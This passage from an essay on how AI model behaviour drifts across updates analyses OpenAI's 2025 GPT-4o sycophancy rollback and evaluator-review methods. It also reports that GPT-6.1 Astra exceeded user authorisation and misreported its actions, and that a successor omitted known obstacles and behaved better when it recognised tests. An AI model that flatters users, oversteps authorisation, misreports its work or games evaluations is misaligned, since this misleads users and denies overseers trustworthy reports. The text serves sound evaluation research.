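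Comparison with a weak opponent can also miss a loss in one quality when others improve. In the earlier example, small losses of honesty reduce the assistant's strength by 0.8 over ten rounds. If greater usefulness adds 2 points in a judge's overall assessment, the net gain is 1.2 and the tenth successor beats the first version about 77% of the time. The developers would see the loss only if they asked judges about honesty separately.

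Even separate questions test only for what the developers thought to ask about. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) supplements preference comparisons with tests of mathematics, factual knowledge and programming. Its method, applied to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, won 29.4% of AlpacaEval 2.0 comparisons, against 19.7% for the original self-rewarding method, and also did better on the other tests. Those tests could reveal a decline in skills that training had not targeted, but not a change in tone or a new tendency to flatter. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 passed comparison tests but was still not a sound release.

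A fault in the opponent can make the same fault in a new version look acceptable. Suppose the frozen model flatters users on 40% of prompts and the new version independently does so on 35%. If judges always prefer the honest answer and split their choices evenly when both models flatter or neither does, the new version wins 52.5% of the comparisons and would pass a test for honesty, despite flattering users on more than a third of prompts. To detect this, developers would have to count flattering answers directly and decide in advance how many they would accept.

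## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT noticeably more flattering, and withdrew it within days. The update had passed the company's usual review, including a trial with users. OpenAI explained the failure in two posts, the short *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that week and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) on 2 May. Neither post includes figures for how often any version of the model flattered users.

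### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI writes that it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since the model's launch in ChatGPT in May 2024, but does not make clear whether they include the April update. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, the company had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, to reduce the problem quickly, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

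Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and many of them had begun to ask it for deeply personal advice.

### Changes that looked good separately

OpenAI combines several reward signals to train its chat models. They cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. The weight on each signal affects the resulting model. Developers often test many small adjustments independently, then combine them into one model and evaluate it for launch.

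The April update combined changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they may have made the model sycophantic. The company believes the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the ratings probably amplified the shift. Memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations, made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

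It is unclear whether OpenAI had used these ratings in training before. In its first post, OpenAI describes them as an ordinary part of teaching its models, but in its second it calls the reward based on them "additional". The software developer Simon Willison was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the ratings this way for the first time, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years (Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*).

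A simplified example shows how separate tests can miss a combined effect. Suppose the reference model flatters users on 10% of prompts and the KL coefficient β is 0.2. The main reward scores a flattering answer one point below a plain one, and each of three changes adds 0.4 points in its favour. The exact solution of the penalised objective then gives these results:

| Changes included | Flattering answer's score minus plain answer's | Share of flattering answers |
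|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | 0.07% |
| One | −0.6 | 0.6% |
| Two | −0.2 | 3.9% |
| All three | +0.2 | 23% |

Each change alone raises flattery by about half a percentage point, which a developer could easily accept. Adding the three increases would predict a rate of 1.5%, but the rate with all three changes is 23%, because the rewards add up inside an exponential. A developer would discover this only by testing the combined model for flattery.

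### How the update passed review

OpenAI tested the combined model with offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts to cover mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results mostly looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mainly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI also evaluated hallucination and deception, but used those evaluations more to track progress than to block releases.

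The Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, so OpenAI had a written standard that did not depend on how the previous version behaved, but none of its launch tests measured sycophancy. Some OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the launch process.

Internal experts also tested the model by talking to it, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the testers did not explicitly flag it. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model felt slightly off.

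OpenAI then gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares versions by giving them to different groups. Such tests track thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers and patterns of use. The users who tried the model seemed to like it, but this result was not fully independent of the training, because thumbs ratings were now part of the reward.

OpenAI had to decide whether vague unease among some testers was enough to hold back a model with good results everywhere else. It launched the update because of users' positive response, and later described this as "the wrong call". Willison considered it the biggest mistake in the process. OpenAI does not say how often similar unease had preceded a real problem, so it is hard to judge how many good updates a stricter rule would have delayed.

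### What OpenAI promised

Most of the changes that OpenAI announced on 2 May correspond to a particular weakness in the review.

| Weakness in April | Promised change |
|---|---|
| Problems with general behaviour did not formally block a launch | Treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as grounds to block one, even if the evidence is qualitative and A/B results look good |
| No launch test measured sycophancy | Add sycophancy evaluations, and improve offline evaluations and A/B tests |
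| User preferences outweighed the testers' doubts | Give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision |
| Only a small group of users tried the model | Add an optional "alpha" phase for volunteers before some launches |
| Tests covered only parts of the Model Spec | Measure more of the behaviour that it describes |
| OpenAI did not announce the update in advance and published sparse notes | Announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations |

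In the earlier post, OpenAI also said it would change its training to steer models explicitly away from sycophancy and give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction. It planned to let users choose among several default personalities.

OpenAI did not promise in either post to compare each update with a fixed earlier version. A sycophancy evaluation could serve a similar purpose if OpenAI kept the prompts and the acceptable score the same across updates.

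### What each baseline would have shown

OpenAI does not disclose what KL penalty it used, if any, or whether it compared the update with the first GPT-4o, so any claim about what a fixed baseline would have shown is an inference.

A KL penalty might have done little to prevent the sycophancy. In the simplified example, the policy trained only on the main reward is 0.10 nats from the reference model, while the sycophantic policy is 0.07 nats from it. The reference already flattered users, and the main reward had been reducing that habit, so weakening the reward moved the policy back toward the reference and lowered the KL. With a better reference that flattered on only 0.1% of prompts, the same three changes would raise flattery to only 0.3%. OpenAI has not published how often its supervised model flattered users, so we can't tell which case is closer to the real one.

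Restarting from the base model might not have helped either. OpenAI describes post-training as a sequence that begins with a pretrained model, which suggests that an update does not have to start from the previous version's weights. But existing models write some of the example answers used in supervised training, so a new version could still learn an earlier one's habits. The new reward would also have affected a policy trained afresh from the base model.

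A frozen copy of the first GPT-4o would have helped only if the judges had been looking for flattery. Users asked only which answer they preferred might well have chosen the April model over the first GPT-4o too. Judges asked which answer was more sycophantic would probably have identified the update, but they could have done so just as well by comparing it with its immediate predecessor, which OpenAI considered balanced enough to restore. If the true rate of flattery were 23%, as in the example, even 20 suitable prompts would have had a 99.5% chance of producing at least one flattering answer.

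A review of the whole record might have brought several weak warnings together. OpenAI knew that it had added a reward for user approval, that staff had worried about sycophancy, that testers disliked something about the tone, and that the Model Spec discouraged flattery. Evaluators who read all of this together could have asked for a sycophancy test before launch, but they would still have had to make the connection themselves, which is much easier in hindsight. The review would also have delayed an update that OpenAI expected to be fairly subtle.

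### One bad update or gradual drift?

The public evidence fits a single bad update better than a long decline. The problem became clear within three days of the rollout starting, and restoring the previous version gave users what OpenAI considered more balanced answers. If sycophancy had been building up steadily over a year, going back one version should have removed only the most recent increase. OpenAI also traces the failure to changes in this update.

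Some evidence still suggests that the update made an existing tendency worse. OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" and had repeatedly adjusted the model's personality and helpfulness. "More balanced" also compares the restored version only with the withdrawn one, and the restored version may have been more flattering than the GPT-4o of May 2024. To settle this, someone would have to give every version the same prompts and count the sycophantic answers. Neither of OpenAI's posts reports such a test.

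Developers had found each change in the update beneficial when they tested it separately, and the harm seems to have come from the combination. This resembles cumulative drift, except that the changes were parts of one release instead of a series of releases. A thorough test of the combined model against its predecessor could therefore have caught this failure without any older baseline.

### The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

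OpenAI has kept at least part of its promise to explain smaller updates. It published a safety report, or system card, for an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 and another for an October update to two smaller models (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026)). OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, which names GPT-4o as the predecessor of GPT-5's main chat model, also claims "significant advances" in reducing sycophancy.

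In September 2026, the company made the opposite decision about a different kind of behaviour. It withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October for long tasks with little human help. In internal tests, the model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them, and it did not always report its actions accurately (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects. The model had improved in other ways, such as giving up less often on difficult tasks (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*).

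In 2025, good results elsewhere had outweighed doubts about behaviour, but this time they did not. The reforms of 2025 may not explain the change, because OpenAI had other reasons to be strict. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, it introduced tests that could block even internal use of its Astra models, as part of tighter controls on their cyber capabilities (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026)). The failures also concerned unauthorised actions and false reports, which are easier to define than a change in tone. The alignment chapter of the GPT-6 Astra card has headings for deception and for obeying restrictions but none for sycophancy, though OpenAI may test for it under another heading.

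Reports of the decision mention two standards. One was the "bar" that Jain referred to, but OpenAI has not published the threshold or the model's scores. The other was the model's predecessor, which was less deceptive, according to Rai, who cites the *Wall Street Journal*. The predecessor was presumably GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, since *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes the new model as a planned improvement on it. GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than a month, so comparing the two could not show drift over several generations.

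That predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was also an uncertain baseline. OpenAI considered it better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as that model in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. A new model could match GPT-6 Astra on that test and still do worse than both older models.

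Changes to the tests make it harder to compare models over longer periods. OpenAI warns that scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with new ones, because its policies, graders and datasets change. When it revised some alignment evaluations in September 2026, it ran GPT-6 Astra on the new versions and published those results too. Running a few older models on the revised tests and publishing their scores would preserve a fixed baseline even as the tests improved.

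OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). According to extracts quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the system card again compares the new model with GPT-6 Astra. The new model performed about as well on most alignment evaluations, but both it and a smaller model released with it were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI released the model despite this fault, which resembles one of those for which it had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Without published scores for GPT-6.1, outsiders cannot tell whether the fault had become less severe or OpenAI had accepted more of it.

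The new model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated. Thezvi argues that similar scores therefore indicate that the situation is getting worse, since the tests are becoming more misleading while the risks grow. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test can match an older model's score while behaving worse in ordinary use, and using the older model as a fixed baseline does not correct for that.

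## Review of the whole record by evaluators who did not approve the steps

Test scores can show that a new model does as well as an old one on what the tests cover, but someone still has to decide whether the total change is acceptable. In a review of the whole record, evaluators who took no part in approving the updates make that decision.

### How a review could work

Before training begins, the developers save the first version of the model and write down what it is for and how it should behave. They also schedule reviews, say after every five updates, because reviews held only when somebody is worried would depend on the people most likely to have stopped noticing the drift.

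At each review, the first and current versions work through the same tasks, and the evaluators read whole conversations instead of single answers because some faults show only over several turns. For instance, an assistant may correct a user's mistake and then withdraw the correction as soon as the user objects. Whole conversations are harder to compare because the user's second message depends on the model's first answer, so the developers can't replay one fixed script to both versions. They need a person or another model to play the user. The instructions for that role are part of the baseline and should stay the same from one review to the next.

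The evaluators see the two versions only as P and Q. For each conversation, they decide whether the model met the written goals. Then they say whether they would accept a switch from P to Q if it were proposed in one step, and whether they would accept the reverse. Someone who dislikes all change will refuse both, so an evaluator who would accept a return to the first version but refuse the move to the current one is objecting to this particular change.

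Hiding the dates conflicts with showing the whole record, since the record gives the order of the versions. The review can deal with this in two stages, in which evaluators first commit to a verdict on P and Q, then read the intermediate versions, the test results and the reasons for each approval. They may then find the reason for a change that had looked arbitrary, or see which update began it. Even in the first stage, some evaluators will guess which version is newer from its style or knowledge of recent events.

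### Which part does the work

The procedure combines a fixed starting point, the whole sequence of versions, and new judges. A developer could find out what each contributes by varying who the judges are and what they see.

| Reviewers | Material | What it adds to ordinary approval |
|---|---|---|
| The approvers | Current version and its predecessor | Nothing |
| The approvers | Current version and the first one | A fixed starting point |
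| The approvers | Every version since the last review | A longer sequence |
| Fresh evaluators | Current version and its predecessor | New judges |
| Fresh evaluators | Every version from the first onwards | All three |

A win-rate test against a frozen checkpoint already provides the fixed starting point. If this test alone caught most of the drift, the developer could skip recruiting new evaluators.

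Showing the versions in sequence might even do harm. An evaluator who reads ten slightly different versions in order in an afternoon may get used to the drift, as the approvers did over a year. This is another reason to ask for a verdict on the first and current versions before showing any in between.

Psychologists have used coins, coloured dots and faces to study how people's judgements adapt. These experiments are only indirect evidence about the review of language models, and the one closest to the problem has not held up.

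### Gradually inflated estimates

In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) put people in a position like an auditor's. In each of 16 rounds, a participant saw a photograph of a jar holding about $10 in pennies, with an estimate of the amount. To approve the estimate, the participant signed a statement that it was accurate to within 10%. Participants earned 4% of each estimate they approved. One time in ten, the computer checked, and anyone who had approved an estimate outside the 10% range lost $5.

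One group saw estimates that were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14. The other saw estimates that rose by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 at the same point. Both groups saw identical estimates over the last six rounds. According to the paper, the gradual group approved 52% of those estimates and the sudden group approved 24%.

Approving a $14 estimate earned 56 cents but carried an average penalty of 50 cents, so knowingly being dishonest paid very little. Three more studies changed the payment or the task.

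| Study | Participants | Measure | Gradual rise | Sudden jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: paid to approve | 76 | Approvals | 52% | 24% |
| 2: paid for own accurate estimate | 74 | Average estimate of about $10 | $11.14 | $10.23 |
| 3: paid to approve | 73 | Approvals | 56% | 32% |
| 3: flat fee | 75 | Approvals | 31% | 16% |
| 4: paid to detect inflation | 65 | Approvals | 19% | 3% |

Taken at face value, the second study would be the most worrying for a developer. It implies that people who saw the gradual rise had partly lost their sense of what $10 in pennies looks like, even when they were rewarded for honesty.

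But Bazerman no longer stands by the paper. He explains why in a February 2025 statement on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors report where the data in their joint work came from. He writes that he took part in a direct replication of a representative study, that it did not confirm the original result, and that he has "lost faith in the paper's claims". He also reports on the site that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and that he never had the raw data and lacks the data needed to reproduce the results.

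Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after accusations of data fabrication in at least four of her studies. She denies the accusations. *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial* (Chavez, 2026) reports that a judge dismissed her claims against the university in November 2026 without deciding whether she had committed misconduct. The article does not name the disputed studies, so it gives no further reason to doubt the 2009 paper. That paper's percentages still deserve no weight, because the replication failed and the data are missing.

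One failed replication leaves open whether people notice gradual change as easily as sudden change. Even if the result had held, it would not have shown how new evaluators judge, because the study included none. Participants in the sudden group had just seen ten accurate estimates, which a new evaluator would not have seen. Testing new evaluators would require a group that joined at round 11.

The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes a different experiment, in which people cheated at double the rate when their opportunities to cheat grew gradually. Because that result concerns people's own conduct, it may apply to a team that pushes its own model a little further each month, but it does not obviously apply to a reviewer who approves somebody else's work.

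### Standards that move with what people see

There is better evidence that judges' standards shift with the examples in front of them. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven studies, and the complete data are public. In the first, 21 students saw 1,000 dots one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and decided whether each was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6% after the first 200. By the end, these students were calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students who saw a constant mix did not change their judgments.

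The same thing happened with more complicated judgements. People began to see milder faces as threats when threatening faces became rare, and they rejected more of the ambiguous research proposals when unethical ones became rare.

In cumulative drift, the fault usually becomes more common, and one of the studies tested a change in that direction. The team raised the share of blue dots from 6% to 50% for some of the 22 participants, who then became less likely to call a given dot blue. If flattery works the same way, approvers who see more of it in each version will gradually stop counting the milder cases as flattery. They could then report a steady rate while the true rate climbs.

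The effect did not require small steps. In another study, the share of blue dots fell in stages for some students and all at once for others, and by the last 200 dots the two groups' judgements had shifted by about the same amount. By then, the group with the sudden drop had already seen 400 dots in the new mix, so they might have noticed the change at first and adapted later. For a developer, this suggests that approvers come to see even a large change as normal if it isn't reversed in the first few weeks, and that their long exposure to the current version may matter more than the size of each update.

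Telling approvers to keep their standards constant may not prevent drift. In a study of 91 students by Levari and colleagues, telling participants to judge each colour the same way throughout did not prevent the shift, and the estimated effect was about 27% larger than with no instruction. When the instruction came with a $10 bonus for the five most consistent participants, the effect was about 30% smaller than with no instruction, but it did not disappear. In a separate study, warning participants that blue dots would become rarer did not remove the effect either.

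The experiments used small groups of students, who judged dots shown for half a second and had nothing to compare them with. A model evaluator can keep the first version's answer open beside the current one, and the experiments do not show whether such a reference would have prevented the shift. They are more direct evidence for using new judges than for using a fixed starting point.

New evaluators' standards can also drift, however, as the students' did within a single session. An evaluator who reads fifty flattering conversations in a row may be more tolerant by the fiftieth, so a review should mix the two versions in random order and keep sessions short.

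The direction of the shift also depends on the task. People searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, because they become less willing to count an ambiguous item. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) contrast this with the dot experiment, where rarity made people more willing to do so. Looking for one dishonest remark in a long conversation seems closer to search, so evaluators may overlook a fault because it is rare. A developer therefore can't correct for changing standards with a fixed adjustment and has to measure the changes.

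### Re-marking old answers

Essay examiners check their standards by re-marking old scripts, and developers can likewise have judges re-mark saved answers. Suppose judges read 300 answers from the first version and mark 60, or 20%, as flattering. A year later, they read 300 answers from the current version and again mark 20%, so nothing seems to have changed.

But the developers have mixed the original 300 answers in with the new ones without telling the judges, who this time mark only 36 of the old answers, or 12%, as flattery. Those answers have not changed, so the judges must have become more lenient. By their present standard, flattery has risen from 12% to 20%.

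Using the same answers twice makes this check efficient. If 30 answers lost their mark and 6 gained one, the net loss is 24. If the judges were merely inconsistent, gains and losses would be about equal, and a split this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 times.

Stiennon and colleagues ran a similar check in 2020 by having their labellers repeatedly compare summaries from the same two unchanging sources, and found no clear shift. A review by fresh evaluators also needs this check because each panel consists of different people, and one may be stricter than the last. If every panel marks the same saved answers, the developers can tell a stricter panel from a worse model.

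A saved copy of a language model can also serve as a judge. It has no memory of earlier reviews, and if its instructions and settings stay the same, it does not become more lenient over the years, but it keeps any bias it started with, such as a preference for long answers.

### New judges with the old weaknesses

New evaluators can make the same mistakes as the people they replace. The users who tried OpenAI's April 2025 update had not approved any of the earlier steps, yet they seemed to like it, while some of the company's own testers had doubts. Independence did not help these users, who had no written goals to refer to and had not been asked about flattery.

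A new panel with the same instructions would probably also have preferred the copied summaries from 2019. Changing the evaluators doesn't help with errors that most people make, or with claims that nobody can check in the time available.

Better information helps more with those errors. An evaluator can see whether a recommended product had the features the model claimed, or what happened when someone ran a program the model wrote. Whole conversations make this easier because they often include the result. For advice about a relationship or a career, the result may take years, and even then it may be hard to say whether the advice caused it.

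### Time, context and taste

Suppose an evaluator needs ten minutes for each conversation. Reviewing sixty conversations from each of the two versions then takes 20 hours, or 60 hours in total for three evaluators. That is practical once or twice a year, but the sample is small. A fault that occurs in 1% of the current version's conversations has only a 45% chance of appearing among the sixty. For a fault that occurs in one conversation in 1,000, the chance is 6%.

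A sample would need about 3,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of including that rarer fault. Reading them would take one person 500 hours, and that person might still overlook it. This kind of review therefore suits habits that appear in much of a model's writing, such as its tone or its readiness to agree. For rare faults, developers need automated searches, which find only what somebody has thought to look for.

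Newcomers also lack context. An evaluator who compared a later Anthropic model with one of the early policies that kept recommending therapy might mistake the missing recommendation for a loss of concern, when the developers had removed it on purpose. The second stage can correct this, but it can also lead evaluators to defer too easily, because the approvers wrote the record and naturally present their decisions as sensible. Keeping the verdicts from both stages would show how often the explanations changed evaluators' minds, and on what subjects.

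Some objections will reflect taste rather than drift. One evaluator may like brief answers that another finds curt. To get a rough measure of how common such objections are, a control group compares sets P and Q that both contain conversations from the same version. If a quarter of that group refuse the switch, a similar refusal rate for the real change is little evidence of drift. With only a dozen people in each group, even 3 refusals against 6 could easily be chance.

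### Written goals and a flawed first version

Evaluators who know where a project started may treat the starting point as correct. If the first version gave dangerous instructions to anyone who asked, these evaluators could mistake the current version's refusals for lost helpfulness. Hiding which version came first reduces this risk, and so does asking evaluators whether each version meets the written goals before asking them about the change.

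| | Current version meets the goals | Current version fails the goals |
|---|---|---|
| **First version meets the goals** | Any change is a matter of taste or of goals not written down | Harmful drift |
| **First version fails the goals** | Improvement | A fault that training kept or replaced with another |

A win-rate test would not distinguish between the two cases in the right-hand column if the current version were slightly better in other respects. An evaluator who knows the goals can also conclude that neither version is good enough, which a choice between two answers does not allow.

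A written goal isn't enough without a test for whether the model meets it, as OpenAI's missing test for sycophancy showed in April 2025. People can also come to interpret a goal differently while its wording stays the same. The students in the dot experiments answered the same question about blue throughout, but what they counted as blue changed. Goals are harder to reinterpret if they come with saved examples, especially borderline ones, and the original team's verdict on each.

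Developers also have good reasons to revise their goals, and a review should not forbid it. They can keep every dated version and ask evaluators to judge the model against both the original goals and the current ones. If the model fails the original goals but meets the revised ones, the evaluators can check whether the team revised the goals before training the model to meet them or after the model had already drifted. A revision made before training is a decision that others can examine, but one made after the drift moves the baseline, even if the new wording sounds reasonable.

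Some cases will fall outside any version of the goals. A document written for a chat assistant may not cover what the model should do once it can run programs or send messages on a user's behalf. Evaluators then have to decide what the original team would have wanted, and two careful panels may disagree.
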